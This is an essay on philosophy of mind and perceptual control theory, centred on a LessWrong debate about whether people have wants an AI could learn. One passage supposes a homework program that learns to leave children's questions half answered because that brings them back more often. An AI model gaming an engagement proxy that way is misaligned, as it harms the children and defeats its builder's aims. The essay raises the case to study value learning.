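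The two helpers also decide different things. The assistant decides only whether the patient will be able to move, while the neurophysiologist decides which movement she makes, even if he always chooses the one she intended. This difference seems to explain our reactions better than feedback does. It would not give us a sharp line, because a neurophysiologist who never departed from his patients' intentions would start to seem like just a mechanism for carrying them out.

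A builder only needs to be able to use the system to bring about what she wants. Unlike Peacocke's patient, she does not need its outputs to be movements of her own body. But how much the system decides still matters. If it carries out a complete list of her instructions, it is more like the assistant. If she gives it a goal and it chooses among thousands of ways to reach that goal, she depends on its choices as a client depends on an architect's.

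Deborah Johnson defended a closer connection between designers and what their systems do. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she argued that designers' intentions shape how a computer system responds to its inputs, and that users add their own intentions when they use it. The system also has a kind of intentionality, tied to that of its designers and users, but she denied that it is a moral agent, because it has no mental states that would amount to intending to act. On this view, a designer can continue to have an effect through a program long after she has stopped working on it. For example, the designer of a tax program that works as she planned has a good claim to be an agent with respect to people's tax returns.

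The claim that building an AI system makes its builder an agent is weaker when the system does something its designers did not plan. Taylor, Yudkowsky and their colleagues describe two obstacles to alignment: specifying the right objective, and avoiding harmful side effects even when the objective does not perfectly match the designer's intentions. A designer who meets either obstacle wants something from the system and acts to get it, but may have little control over whether she gets it.

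The third premise therefore needs to include control. A person is an agent with respect to something if she wants it and acts on that want in a way that gives her some control over it. A builder meets this condition if her system does what she wants and she can correct it when it doesn't. If the system escapes her control, she is still an agent with respect to building it, and she did try to get the result she wanted. But on the stricter reading, her agency with respect to that result is most doubtful in cases like this, where the alignment problem is most serious.

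### The reply from "should"

Steiner accepted that people have wants in the everyday sense, but he answered that an AI's model of him would reproduce only the fact that somebody can describe him as wanting something. He added that people can describe him as wanting many different things.

The commenter responded that any discussion of what AI we *should* build already relies on some notion of wanting. In a short invented dialogue, one character says that humans don't want things, so it would be bad to make an AI that assumes they do. The other asks what "bad" means. The first replies that, for the purposes of the conversation, it means not leading to what the agents involved collectively want. When the other asks what "want" means, the first has no answer. The commenter compared this to the idea that proofs of God's existence reveal a notion of God already present in how a society talks.

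Steiner then rewrote the dialogue with a character who shares his view. This character says that "bad" refers to what he happens to want, according to his current model of himself. The other character objects that an AI could find this model and use it to locate his real wants. The first character answers that he has several such models, all vague and fallible, so the AI would not reach a unique result.

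The second character argues again, saying that Steiner's character will eventually choose something and that his choice will surely show what he really wanted. Steiner's character replies that "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" doesn't help anyone make a choice. This is a good reply, because someone hesitating between two jobs can't find out which one she wants by being told that she will want whichever she takes.

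The commenter's original character fell into the trap partly because he defined "bad" in terms of what agents want. He could have said that an AI is bad if it causes suffering, whatever anybody wants. The commenter could answer that the character was presumably asking what to build in order to decide, and that anyone deciding has to care about some answers more than others. Elsewhere in the thread, the commenter made the related point that to make a decision you have to think of yourself as controlling what you do, even if you also regard yourself as a mechanism.

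This reply works against somebody who claims to want nothing while asking for advice about what to build. But Barry Stroud pointed out in 1968 that arguments of this kind may show only that we have to believe something, not that it is true. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without treating herself as wanting things. Showing that she does want them would take a further argument, and showing that there is a single correct account of what she wants would take another. Steiner accepted that people have everyday wants, so only the last point was in dispute, and the dialogue does not address it.

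The two eventually came close to agreeing. The commenter conceded that nobody can simply read a perfect, timeless want off a person's physical state, and suggested answers to some of the difficulties with everyday wants. If people's wants change over time, an AI could do what they want now. If a person uses several models of herself, her brain presumably has some way of weighing them, and researchers could try to find out what it is. The commenter saw a more serious problem in the fact that any such model works only in a limited range of situations, and offered no solution beyond more philosophy or psychology.

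### What this gives value learning

The builder argument gives a reason to look for wants in value learning. People who ask which AI to build are trying to bring about some outcomes rather than others, so a model of them that omits this also omits what they are asking for. The argument doesn't provide a way for an AI to choose between different descriptions of what those people want.

Suppose a woman builds a program to help children with their homework. Her design is consistent with wanting children to learn, wanting them to come back every day, and wanting to sell subscriptions. She is an agent with respect to the program under any of these descriptions of her goal. But if the program finds that children come back more often when it leaves their questions half answered, it matters a great deal which description the program uses.

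In *The AI is the model*, Steiner discussed the hope that developers could plug a separate component, containing only a person's preferences, into an AI that would do the planning. Knowing that the woman is an agent does not give developers the contents of this component.

It might help to ask the woman what she wants. Another participant in the LessWrong thread argued that the comparison with a thermostat ignores people's ability to examine their own desires, and that a good model of human desires must include that ability. Steiner mostly agreed, but he thought introspection is better at producing talk than a utility function. The woman might sincerely say she cares most about learning without having considered how much income she would give up for it.

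*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a method Armstrong proposed for combining such evidence. The method starts from *partial preferences*, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another. Each judgement belongs to the model of the situation that the person was using when she expressed it. Some judgements are about other preferences, so the method sorts them all into levels and combines them from the top down, updating its own procedure after each level. The final result is a utility function over whole histories of the world.

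The woman might prefer long sessions when she thinks about revenue and short ones when she thinks about her daughter. Suppose she also thinks her judgements as a parent should count for more than her judgements as a seller. The method would start with this higher-level preference and use it to settle the conflict in favour of short sessions.

Unlike the builder argument, this at least provides a way to choose. But someone still has to work out what she had in mind when she made each judgement, and decide how to combine preferences at the top level before any of them have changed the procedure. Her higher-level preferences may also conflict if she thinks that a company which ignores revenue will end up helping nobody.

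The argument also does not cover the children, who did not build the program and may never have wondered what sort of AI there should be. The commenter accepted this limit, thinking that when people model humans for use in AI, it is enough to achieve the modelers' goals. That may be enough for the woman, but an AI meant to serve all of humanity would also have to learn what everyone else wants.

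## Whether control models can describe a project such as writing a book

The commenter's third claim was that control-theoretic models of people could not produce control theory. A single loop with a fixed set point could not. A thermostat set to 20 °C can keep a room at that temperature, but it has no way to detect that the people in the house would sleep better at 18 °C. Some thermostats lower their set point at night, but only on a schedule that a person programmed.

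People also work towards things that nobody has thought of yet. Powers gives the example of Harold Black, a Bell Laboratories engineer who wanted to build reliable telephone amplifiers from imperfect parts. One morning in the late 1920s, Black suddenly understood how to analyse negative feedback. That analysis can't have been his set point the day before, because he would have had to know it already to measure his distance from it. He could still have had a set point for a property, such as how little an amplifier's output changes as its parts age, without knowing what design would have that property. But Black had to respond to the error by trying something new, while a thermostat can only supply more or less heat.

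A set point also seems to be the wrong kind of aim for someone who wants to do as well as possible. Blom, Powers and colleagues (1993), in *Closed Loop*, discuss the objection that holding something steady is incompatible with top performance. In a high jump, for example, only the greatest height counts. An author who wants to write the best book she can is in a similar position, because any book could be better. But most authors stop when the book seems good enough, which fits a set point better than it fits an endless search for a maximum.

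### Levels of control

Powers argued that a set point need not be fixed, because one control system can adjust another's. In *An Outline of Control Theory* (1988), he describes a motorised gun of the kind that control systems aimed during the Second World War. If you push down on the barrel, it feels completely rigid, because the motor cancels your push before the barrel visibly moves. But the operator can swing the barrel around by turning a knob with two fingers, because the knob changes the set point.

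Perceptual control theory holds that the nervous system is a hierarchy of control systems. At the lowest level, 600 to 800 small systems each keep the strain in one tendon at a set point. A second-level system perceives some combination of their signals and corrects errors by changing their set points, and a third-level system does the same to second-level systems. Only the lowest level moves anything, so a pianist and a typist both do everything by changing the set points for their tendons.

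Powers called the theory "perceptual" because he thought each system keeps its own perception steady and lets its actions vary. A driver, for example, turns the steering wheel however the wind and the road require to keep her view through the windscreen as it should be.

Several higher systems can share the same lower ones. Suppose a woman is carrying a tray, with her left hand at height *L* and her right hand at height *R*. She wants to control the tray's average height, *h*, and its tilt, *t*:

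*h* = (*L* + *R*)/2

*t* = *L* − *R*

Solving these for the two hands gives

*L* = *h* + *t*/2

*R* = *h* − *t*/2

To hold the tray level at 100 cm, she needs both hands at 100 cm. To tilt it by 4 cm at the same average height, she needs her left hand at 102 cm and her right at 98 cm. Each hand's set point is the sum of the outputs of two higher systems, one controlling height and the other tilt. Both systems can succeed because height and tilt can vary independently.

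Powers proposed eleven levels: intensity, sensation, configuration, transition, event, relationship, category, sequence, program, principle and system concept. He arrived at the list largely by examining his own experience. He claimed that higher perceptions depend on lower ones, so we can change a higher perception only by changing some of those below it.

### Writing a chapter

Suppose that a psychologist is writing a chapter on control theory. Powers named the levels, but the entries below are only one way of applying them to her:

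| Level | What she perceives | Set point | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Strain in a finger tendon | Enough to press a key | A stiff key |
| Sensation | Colour of the letters | Black | A stray click turns them red |
| Configuration | Position of her hands | Index fingers on F and J | The cat nudges her arm |
| Transition | Speed of the scrolling text | Slow enough to read | Her finger slips on the mouse wheel |
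| Event | A word appearing | "Feedback" | A key sticks, and the "b" is missing |
| Relationship | A diagram's distance from its explanation | On the same page | A new paragraph pushes the diagram overleaf |
| Category | The kind of device the chapter calls a thermostat | A control system | A co-author calls it a stimulus-response device |
| Sequence | Order of the sections | Definitions before equations | An editor moves the equations to the front |
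| Program | How the chapter treats technical terms | If a term is new, define it; otherwise just use it | Somebody deletes a definition |
| Principle | How clear the chapter is | Clear to a first-year student | A reviewer asks for more jargon |
| System concept | What kind of scientist she is | An honest one | A sponsor asks her to leave out a failed experiment |

If a student reads the draft and can't follow the explanation of gain, the chapter's clarity is below the author's set point. The author can't change clarity directly, but she can decide to put a worked example before the equation. This changes the sentence order she wants, which changes the words she wants on the screen and therefore the keys she presses. If a key sticks, she presses harder, and the outline stays the same.

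The hierarchy therefore allows one project to contain corrections on very different timescales. Powers estimated a lag of about 50 milliseconds for the lowest systems and up to a second for the highest ones working at full speed. Some control processes take far longer. He gave the example of his own effort to apply control theory to people, which he reckoned in 1988 had been going on for 36 years.

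It also gives the author more than one response to the same error. If her laptop breaks, she can dictate the chapter or write it by hand.

*Behavior: The Control of Perception* (Powers, 1973) describes a conflict between two control systems that pull the same variable towards set points far apart. Between those set points, both systems pull as hard as they can and cancel each other out. Because neither can pull any harder, an ordinary disturbance moves the variable freely. A system relaxes only when the variable gets close to its set point, and the other system then pulls the variable back.

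Powers's example was a person who wants both to be nice and to stand up for himself. He drifts between the two, apologising as soon as he has spoken firmly and making a cutting remark as soon as somebody coaxes him into a smile. Similarly, our author might want a chapter to be 10 pages long for brevity and 20 for completeness. Powers's account predicts that she will let editors move it from 13 pages to 17 without much complaint, but will resist changes that bring it close to 10 or 20.

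### Test-operate units

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a better-known hierarchy in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), published the same year as the first full papers by Powers and his colleagues. Its basic unit is the TOTE ("test, operate, test, exit"). A carpenter tests whether a nail sticks up, hits it, tests again, and stops when it is flush with the wood. Hitting the nail contains smaller units for lifting the hammer and bringing it down.

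Powers thought the TOTE's success was unfortunate. He considered it a mistake to describe control as alternating between errors and corrections, because a control system senses and acts at the same time. A driver watches the road while steering, rather than waiting until the car has left its lane, completing a correction and then looking again.

Powers was surely right about driving. But writing a chapter has separate stages of drafting, reading and revising, and an exit, when the writer sends the chapter off and starts on something else. The TOTE describes this more naturally than a loop that never switches off. Powers could reply that the loop remains ready to act, because the writer would complain if the publisher printed the pages in the wrong order.

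### The test for a controlled variable

Any observer can invent a set point to fit what a person has done, so Powers needed a way to find out which variables people really control. His method, known as the test for the controlled variable, has four steps:

1. Guess which variable the person is keeping steady.
2. Choose a gentle disturbance, and work out how far it would move that variable if nobody opposed it.
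3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. If the variable moves as far as expected, reject the guess. If it moves much less, check that the person's actions are the reason.

In experiments where the disturbance varies continuously, Powers measured the result with a *stability factor*:

*S* = 1 − (expected spread ÷ observed spread)

The spread is the standard deviation of the variable, or how much it typically varies around its average. If the person does nothing, the observed spread equals the expected one and *S* is 0. If the observed spread is a tenth of what it would have been without the person's actions, *S* is 1 − 10, or −9.

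An editor can apply a rougher version of the test to an author. Suppose he deletes a paragraph that explains gain, and she objects. She might be controlling the wording of the paragraph, whether the chapter explains gain, or just the chapter's length, and further changes will help to distinguish between these:

| What the editor does | If she controls the wording | If she controls whether the chapter explains gain | If she controls the length |
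|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the paragraph | Restores it word for word | Explains gain again, perhaps differently | Adds a paragraph on anything |
| Replaces it with an equally good explanation of the same length | Restores her own | Leaves the new one | Leaves the new one |
| Leaves it alone and adds a page elsewhere | Does nothing about it | Does nothing about it | Cuts a page |

This seems a sensible way to find out what an author cares about, even if she can't say. But the answer is less certain than in a laboratory. If she does nothing about the missing paragraph, she may never have wanted the chapter to explain gain. She may also have been too polite to object, or have come to agree that the chapter is clearer without it. In that last case, on Powers's theory, explaining gain was under control until the editor intervened, and a system that controls clarity then lowered its set point.

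### Tracking experiments

Most of the experimental evidence comes from much simpler tasks. In a typical tracking experiment, a person uses a handle or a mouse to keep a cursor on a target while a computer pushes the cursor about unpredictably. Parker (2018), in *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, reviewed the studies that compared people's performance on such tasks with a model based on Powers's theory. He found 193 articles, of which 13 met his criteria. These had 53 participants in total, 20 of them in a single study by his own group. In five of the studies, the only participant was one of the authors.

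In two of the studies, the correlation between the handle and the cursor was between 0 and 0.1, while the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was about −0.98. The participants were therefore cancelling the disturbance almost exactly, even though the screen did not show it separately. The position of the cursor, which they could see, was almost useless for predicting the position of their hands. An article in The Psychologist lists this lack of a reliable relationship between input and output as one of the theory's main predictions.

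A defender of stimulus-response models could answer that what people see determines the handle's speed rather than its position. Comparisons between complete models are therefore more informative. In 1999 Bourbon and Powers compared a control model with two models that lacked feedback. One of the models without feedback failed when the target's speed became unpredictable, and both failed when the computer also disturbed the cursor. The control model tracked the target in every condition, as the participant did. But a later study by Marken included a simple reaction-time task, and a model without feedback fitted those results as well as a control model did.

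In 1989, Marken and Powers reversed the effect of the handle at intervals during a trial, so that a movement that had sent the cursor up now sent it down. For about half a second, participants drove the cursor further from the target. Then they reversed their own movements and regained control. They had passed a test close to the one that Kenton and colleagues applied to the thermostat by rewiring its heater. Marken and Powers modelled this with another control system above the one that moved the cursor, so the higher system in a hierarchy can change how a lower loop acts as well as its set point.

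The theory also says that set points come from inside the person, which Powers tried to show in another experiment from 1989. Acting as the participant, he moved the cursor in a changing pattern of his own for part of a trial. He then used the model to infer a changing set point from the recorded movements. With this set point, the model reproduced the movements with a correlation of 0.998. This is limited evidence for the theory, because he had inferred the set point from the same movements he used it to explain.

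Predictions of new behaviour are better evidence, and three studies in Parker's review include them. In the longest study, Bourbon fitted a model to a person's tracking and used it to predict how the same person would track five years later. Parker's group tested 20 people in sessions a week apart and found that set points differed between people but stayed fairly constant for each person. Some people, for example, consistently kept the cursor a little to one side of the target.

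Marken's 1986 experiment is probably the best test of two levels at once. Six people saw three lines on a screen and had to keep the distances between them constant. They moved two of the lines with a paddle in each hand, the third moved by itself, and the computer disturbed all of them. People controlled the distances and let the positions of their two lines change. The distances varied only about a twelfth as much as they would have without control (an average stability factor of about −11). The positions of the two lines varied about half as much as they would have without control (a factor of about −1).

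Marken's model had two systems that controlled the positions of the lines, and two higher systems that perceived the distances and adjusted the set points of the lower two. The model's movements had a correlation of 0.98 with the participants' movements. This is good evidence that people can control a relationship by changing set points for positions. But most tracking trials last for a minute or less, and the participants don't have to decide what is worth tracking.

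### Evidence at the upper levels

*Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about Powers's book, found his lower levels of control the most convincing. They explain, for example, why different diseases cause different tremors. A control loop that overcorrects swings back and forth, and slower loops swing more slowly. Powers matched tremors of about ten cycles a second to his lowest level and Parkinson's tremor, at about three cycles a second, to his second level. The reviewer found this illuminating but pointed out that Parkinson's disease usually damages a different part of the brain from where Powers put his second level.

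There is much less evidence for the higher levels of the hierarchy. Marken has studied the control of sequences and programs, partly in "The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception" in *Closed Loop*. In one of his computer demonstrations, coloured shapes appear one after another according to a rule. For example, a blue shape follows a circle and a red shape follows a square. When the rule changes, the participant can restore it by pressing a key. To do this, she has to perceive the rule across successive shapes, because it isn't visible in any single one.

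This task is a real advance on keeping a cursor on a line. However, the participant doesn't produce the shapes, so the task does not show that a system for controlling programs works by setting the set points of lower systems. "Press the key when the rule breaks" also fairly describes what she does, and that sounds much like a stimulus and a response. By contrast, an author trying to make an argument work must find out what is wrong with it and think of a repair.

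Psychologists have done far more research on the levels that concern a person's standards and self-image, but most of it had other aims. Beginning in the 1980s, Charles Carver and Michael Scheier built a theory of self-regulation on Powers's upper levels. They distinguished goals about what to be, such as a good scientist, from goals about what to do, such as finishing a chapter. They claimed that people compare themselves with their standards mainly when something draws their attention to themselves.

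In an experiment published by Carver in 1975, people believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes. Those who approved of punishment gave stronger shocks than those who disapproved of it, but only when sitting in front of a mirror. This fits the idea that drawing people's attention to themselves, as a mirror does, makes them compare their behavior with a standard. It does not show that people keep anything constant, because the experiment did not disturb the strength of the shocks to see whether they would restore it.

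Carver and Scheier also added a second loop, which controls how fast a person is making progress. If an author expects to write two pages a day and writes three, she will feel pleased and may ease off the next day. If she writes only one, she will feel bad and try harder, or give up if she doubts that she can ever finish. Powers's basic loop has no obvious way of giving up, so the second loop makes the theory more realistic. It also makes the theory more flexible, because the same error can now lead to more effort or less.

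Robertson (1999), in *Testing the self as a control system*, complained that many studies had shown that people behave differently when something draws attention to their self-image or threatens it, but that few researchers had asked why. Robertson's group proposed that the self functions as a control system, and looked for a test in which people would counteract disturbances predictably and not just more often than chance. This standard is demanding because a researcher has to say beforehand what a particular person will defend.

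A test of whether people control their self-image would have to rule out other reasons for objecting to a description. If a woman thinks of herself as punctual and a friend calls her unreliable, she will probably object, but she may only dislike insults or tend to correct any false statement. A better test would also include praise that doesn't fit, such as telling an easy-going woman that she has iron discipline. If she controls her self-image, she should correct the compliment too, whereas someone who just wants to think well of herself would accept it.

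In 1982, William Swann and Craig Hill studied people who saw themselves as dominant or submissive, and had somebody tell them they were the opposite. When participants had a chance to respond, they tended to act more in line with their self-image. For example, those who saw themselves as submissive acted more submissively after hearing that they were dominant. This supports the idea that people resist disturbances to their self-image in either direction, though the study compared groups and did not fit a control model to any individual's behavior.

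Nobody has built and tested a control model that covers every level from a scientist's idea of herself to the movements of her fingers. Marken writes that control theory can model everything from tensing muscles to writing poems, but there is far more evidence that it can model tensing muscles than writing poems.

### Do the upper levels only rename intentions?

A sceptic can say that the upper levels add nothing to ordinary talk about intentions. We already knew that the author intends her chapter to be clear, and it doesn't help to add that she has a set point for clarity. Worse, it seems we can't use the model to predict which paragraphs she will rewrite unless we know, independently of the model, what she finds unclear.

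The usual reply is that the theory makes testable claims about what a person keeps constant. *Book Review* finds this unconvincing because a supporter could explain away a failed prediction. Suppose Lenin was controlling how much he did for communism. If we hid his pen and paper, he should have found another way to serve the cause. But if he didn't, the supporter could say that he was really controlling something else, perhaps his social status, and would have been just as happy as a rock star.

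A reader commented that somebody had already run the experiment, and linked to an account of Lenin writing in invisible ink. The account rules out the hypothesis that Lenin wrote only because he had a pen and paper handy, but it doesn't show whether he was controlling for communism, status or simply writing.

A failed test refutes the guess about the variable tested. The reviewer's worry applies instead to the more general claim that people are always controlling some variable, because researchers can always try another. They could reduce this problem by naming the variable, the disturbance and the expected response before each test. If their guesses about authors and politicians kept failing, it would be reasonable to stop looking for set points at that level, even though no single failure would prove there were none.

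Some of the theory's predictions also go beyond what ordinary talk of intentions would lead us to expect. If our author has a set point for clarity, she should resist changes in both directions, and make the chapter more demanding if an editor has simplified it too much. If she also has two incompatible set points for its length, she should hardly resist changes within some range of lengths. It counts in the theory's favour that these predictions can be tested and might prove false.

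The sceptic's complaint about missing answers is harder to address. According to Marken, Powers knew as an engineer that a control system could be built to do anything it could perceive. A thermostat can perceive temperature with a strip of metal, but to perceive the clarity of a chapter you have to understand English and have some idea of what students know. Most of the author's skill lies in this ability, and the theory does little to explain how it works. It describes what she does after judging a paragraph unclear much better than how she makes that judgement.

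However, renaming intentions as set points would not make the intentional theory false. A set point for clarity would represent an outcome and move the author towards it, so it would be a desire. A control model would also have to explain what Bratman noticed about plans, such as why intending two incompatible things seems irrational and not merely ineffective. If control theorists could supply the missing details, they would have explained how desires and intentions work, and would have no reason to deny that people have them.

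### Where a new set point comes from

Each level in the hierarchy gets its set point from the level above. A scientist writing a book wants a worked example because she wants the chapter to be clear, and she wants it to be clear because of the kind of scientist she wants to be. This chain can't go on forever, so the highest set points need another source.

Powers's answer was *reorganisation*, a process that changes the connections in the hierarchy at random until certain basic errors fall. He took the idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, and credited the psychologist Donald Campbell with an independent version. Someone at an unmarked door can't work out whether to push or pull, so they try one and, if the door stays shut, try the other. Reorganisation applies similar trial and error to the control systems themselves. It goes faster when the basic errors are large and stops when they reach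 zero.

The basic errors are in variables such as blood sugar and body temperature, whose set points Powers supposed we inherit. He thought these variables might also include the total amount of error in the brain. A scientist's new theory of amplifiers will usually have little effect on her blood sugar, but if total error counts, an unsolved problem could drive reorganisation by itself.

Powers used the bacterium *E. coli*, which cannot steer, to show that random change can be an effective way to find something useful. It swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the concentration of food is rising, it waits longer before the next tumble. According to Powers, it would reach the food only about 30 per cent faster if it could steer.

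The bacterium succeeds because it can continually sense whether conditions in the water are getting better. A combination lock shows how much this matters. If the lock has four ten-digit dials, someone who tries combinations at random, without remembering earlier ones, will need 10,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, she could set them one at a time and would need an average of 40.

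Writing is sometimes like the lock that clicks, because an author who changes one sentence can often tell at once whether it is better. Thinking of a new theory may be more like the silent lock, because half of the right idea may work no better than none of it. Someone with an unpopular theory may also wait months for a journal to reject her paper, and then not know which part of it to change.

Powers proposed a mechanism that could speed up the search, which he called the imagination connection. In his model, a signal that would normally give a lower system its set point can instead return as a perception, so that a person experiences the result without acting. The author could try ten outlines this way in an afternoon, reject nine that seem unclear, and adopt the tenth as her set point, which would give her a new target that nobody else had supplied. The model doesn't explain why those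 ten outlines occurred to her and not others.

A person can also remove an error by lowering an old standard. Powers remarked that a wise person redefines what she is controlling so that she can succeed, rather than putting up with a long-lasting error. An author who has failed to persuade psychologists might decide that she only wanted to make progress. This is often good advice, but it means reorganisation could reduce total error just as well by making a scientist give up as by making her discover something.

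Powers admitted that he did not know much about reorganisation, and that it might be too slow to account for how much a person learns in a lifetime. Parker's review found only one study that looked for reorganisation. That study tested whether people's gain, or how strongly they corrected their errors, changed during long tracking trials. It did not test whether they had found new goals.

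## Whether a theory of people must be able to predict its own authors

People invented control theory, so a complete theory of human behaviour ought to cover their inventing it. The commenter on Steiner's post turned this thought into an objection to control models of people. In steps, the argument is:

1. A good enough model of humans would generate the things humans do, including making models of humans. It would therefore generate itself.
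2. People who merely acted on stimulus and response would not spontaneously write a book about control theory.
3. A good enough model therefore does not describe everyone as acting on stimulus and response.
4. It therefore describes at least some humans as agents, with the goals that led them to make the model.

The commenter offered this argument as speculation, and it has a large gap. Someone can reject stimulus-response models without accepting that people act on desires and intentions, because a control system is not a stimulus-response device either. To argue against control models this way, we would have to replace the second step with the premise that people who merely kept their perceptions near set points would not write a book about control theory.

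That premise is much less obvious. Powers's hierarchy at least sketches how such people might write a theory, although it leaves the origin of new ideas mostly unexplained. The premise could still be true, but its defenders need evidence about what control systems can learn to do, and the limits of a doorbell don't provide it.

After the repair, the argument is also no longer an objection to the control-theoretic account, though the commenter could keep its conclusion. On that account, a person who controls variables is already an agent, so a control model that could generate its own authors would describe them as agents in that sense.

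The first step sets too high a standard for most models. An epidemiologist might model people as particles that infect one another when they meet. Her model may predict when the hospitals will fill up, but it won't predict that one of those people will become an epidemiologist, and nobody considers that a flaw. The standard is reasonable only for a model that is meant to cover everything people do or that has to capture what its makers want. The commenter had in mind value learning, where a model has to do the latter.

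### Three meanings of "generate"

Steiner asked what "generate" meant, and offered an extreme case. Imagine a model that tracks every particle in people's bodies and surroundings. It reproduces everything they do and never mentions a want. Whether it generates itself depends on which of these we mean:

- *Simulation*. If somebody runs the model from a suitable starting point, a book on control theory comes out.
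- *Cheap prediction*. Somebody with limited time and computing power can use the model to work out that people will write such a book.
- *Explanation*. The model tells us why people wrote the book, and what would have led them to write a different one or none at all.

The particle model can generate itself, because simulating the particles would also simulate the people who invent the model. The commenter accepted this, given enough computing power, but replied that without some concept of agency, a human can't use physics to predict that humans will invent physics. This seems right for prediction with limited computing power. Nobody could work out from the positions of the atoms in England in 1600 that Newton would publish the *Principia* in 1687.

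But this partly reflects our own limits, which Dennett's Martians would not share. The commenter allowed that an AI might not share them either. This matters for value learning, where an AI will be using the model. If the AI can predict people without any concept of wanting, its success does not guarantee that anything inside it corresponds to their wants.

The particle model also explains very little. We could use it to find which nerve impulses moved Harold Black's pen when he analyzed feedback. He might have lost interest in the problem if someone had given him amplifier parts that never aged. We could check this by rerunning the model with those parts, but we would hardly think to do so unless we already had some idea of what he was trying to achieve.

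The commenter then asked about a simpler model, in which a person is a complicated thermostat that makes decisions by following a flowchart. He or she suggested that nobody using this model would predict that a human would write a post about humans being complicated thermostats. Steiner wasn't sure that was true if the flowchart could imitate a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own earlier state back into itself and so has a kind of memory. He was right to hesitate, because today's language models are also mechanisms that repeat simple steps many times, and they readily write essays about thermostats.

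Even a stimulus-response device could write one in principle. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply. If that conversation counts as the stimulus, the machine only responds to stimuli. However, nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10<sup>400</sup> strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Someone would also have to think of all the replies. So the commenter's premise about stimulus and response is safe enough in practice, though it isn't logically necessary.

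Steiner's best example was a model with several psychological parts, none of which stands for wanting. Together, the parts account for what people ordinarily explain by a desire, and they strengthen or weaken one another's effects depending on the situation. Such a model might still reproduce everything people say about their wants, and it would need far less computing power than the particle model.

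There is some evidence that people are partly like this. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half. He chose a picture of a chicken with one hand and a picture of a shovel with the other. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that gave this explanation had not chosen the shovel.

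| Model | Simulates its authors? | Predicts them cheaply? | Explains them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every particle | Yes, in principle | No | Hardly at all |
| Flowchart as rich as a neural network | Perhaps | Perhaps, on a computer | Only if someone works out what its parts do |
| Wanting spread over several parts | Yes, if the model works | Perhaps | Yes, as far as we understand the parts |
| "They wanted to understand behaviour" | No | Yes, roughly | Yes, roughly |

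The model with several parts could therefore generate its authors in all three senses, and it could still include agency. A town with no mayor still has a government if a council, some clerks and a court govern it together. Similarly, if several parts of an author together represent a finished book and keep her working towards it, she has a desire to finish the book, even though no single part of her is that desire. Steiner's example is a good reason to doubt that an AI could find one component containing a person's wants, but not to doubt that the person has wants.

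### Predicting Kasparov

The commenter answered that you might manage to use such a model on yourself, but not on people cleverer than you. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays somebody chosen at random. If you could predict each of his moves, you could play as well as he does by making the moves you predicted. You can't predict them, but you can still be confident that he will win, because he wants to and is very good at chess.

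As the commenter admitted, statistics would give the same answer. Chess players have ratings based on their past results, and the usual formula for the score that a player can expect from one game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 at its peak. Against a club player rated 1,550, *D* is 1,300 and his expected score is about 0.9994 out of a possible 1. The formula takes no account of his moves or his wants.

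Suppose, though, that he is playing a small child he wants to encourage. His rating is the same, but anyone who knows what he wants will expect him to lose. So knowing what someone wants can improve a prediction even when we have an excellent record of past results.

The example also suggests how much we can ask of a model of theorists. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre adapted an argument from Karl Popper and imagined someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. Once he explains to a friend that a wheel has a rim, spokes and an axle, nobody else can invent it, because he has just done so. In the same way, a model that predicted control theory in detail before anyone had thought of it would already contain control theory, so the commenter can't reasonably ask for that. A fair test is whether the model would lead us to expect people to produce *some* theory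 of how people behave.

### Theories that leave out the theorist

Philosophers had applied theories of behaviour to their authors long before this exchange. Hans Jonas did so in his critique of cybernetics, which appeared in 1953 and again in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He complained that the cyberneticist explains everyone's behaviour, purposes and thoughts except his own. A cyberneticist who is asked why he accepts cybernetics will say that he thinks it is true, or at least useful, and won't mention feedback loops.

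Jonas's argument requires both that the theorist accepts the theory because he cares whether it is true and that a feedback mechanism cannot care about anything. He supported the second premise by comparing machines with living things. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep going to exist, so it has needs and something is at stake for it. Nahas finds a related complaint among the continental philosophers who criticised cybernetics mid-century, that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it.

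The best reply is that a control theorist need not make an exception for himself. Powers described his own decades of work on the theory as a control process. He could say that he had a set point for agreement between his theory and his experiments, and that he changed the theory when they disagreed. Jonas would answer that this describes how Powers corrected his theory without explaining why it mattered to him. That is a fair challenge, but it applies equally to a control model of someone making soup, so it is no stronger when the person is a theorist.

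A participant in another LessWrong discussion argued that theorists in particular need set points. To read a theorem, you have to keep to the rule that "+" means addition, and to think about the theorem, you have to keep it in mind. More generally, anyone who reflects on a belief and still holds it must think it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. That process includes their own reasoning, so they must think they are reasoning well, and they are unlikely to reason well without trying to. The participant equated trying with having a set point.

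If this were right, control theory would be unusually well suited to explaining its authors. A critic doubted two steps in the argument: that whatever functions well must be trying to, and that trying is just having a set point. The critic was right to doubt at least the first, since a pocket calculator adds reliably without trying to do anything. The argument is more convincing about a person checking a long proof. She has to notice when her attention has drifted and go back to the line she misread, which is very like a control system correcting an error.

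The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead put a more specific challenge to B. F. Skinner at a Harvard dinner in 1934. After Skinner enthusiastically explained behaviourism, Whitehead agreed that it might account for most human behaviour, but not for language. He asked Skinner to explain why he, Whitehead, was sitting there saying "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." Skinner began outlining *Verbal Behavior* the next morning and published it in 1957.

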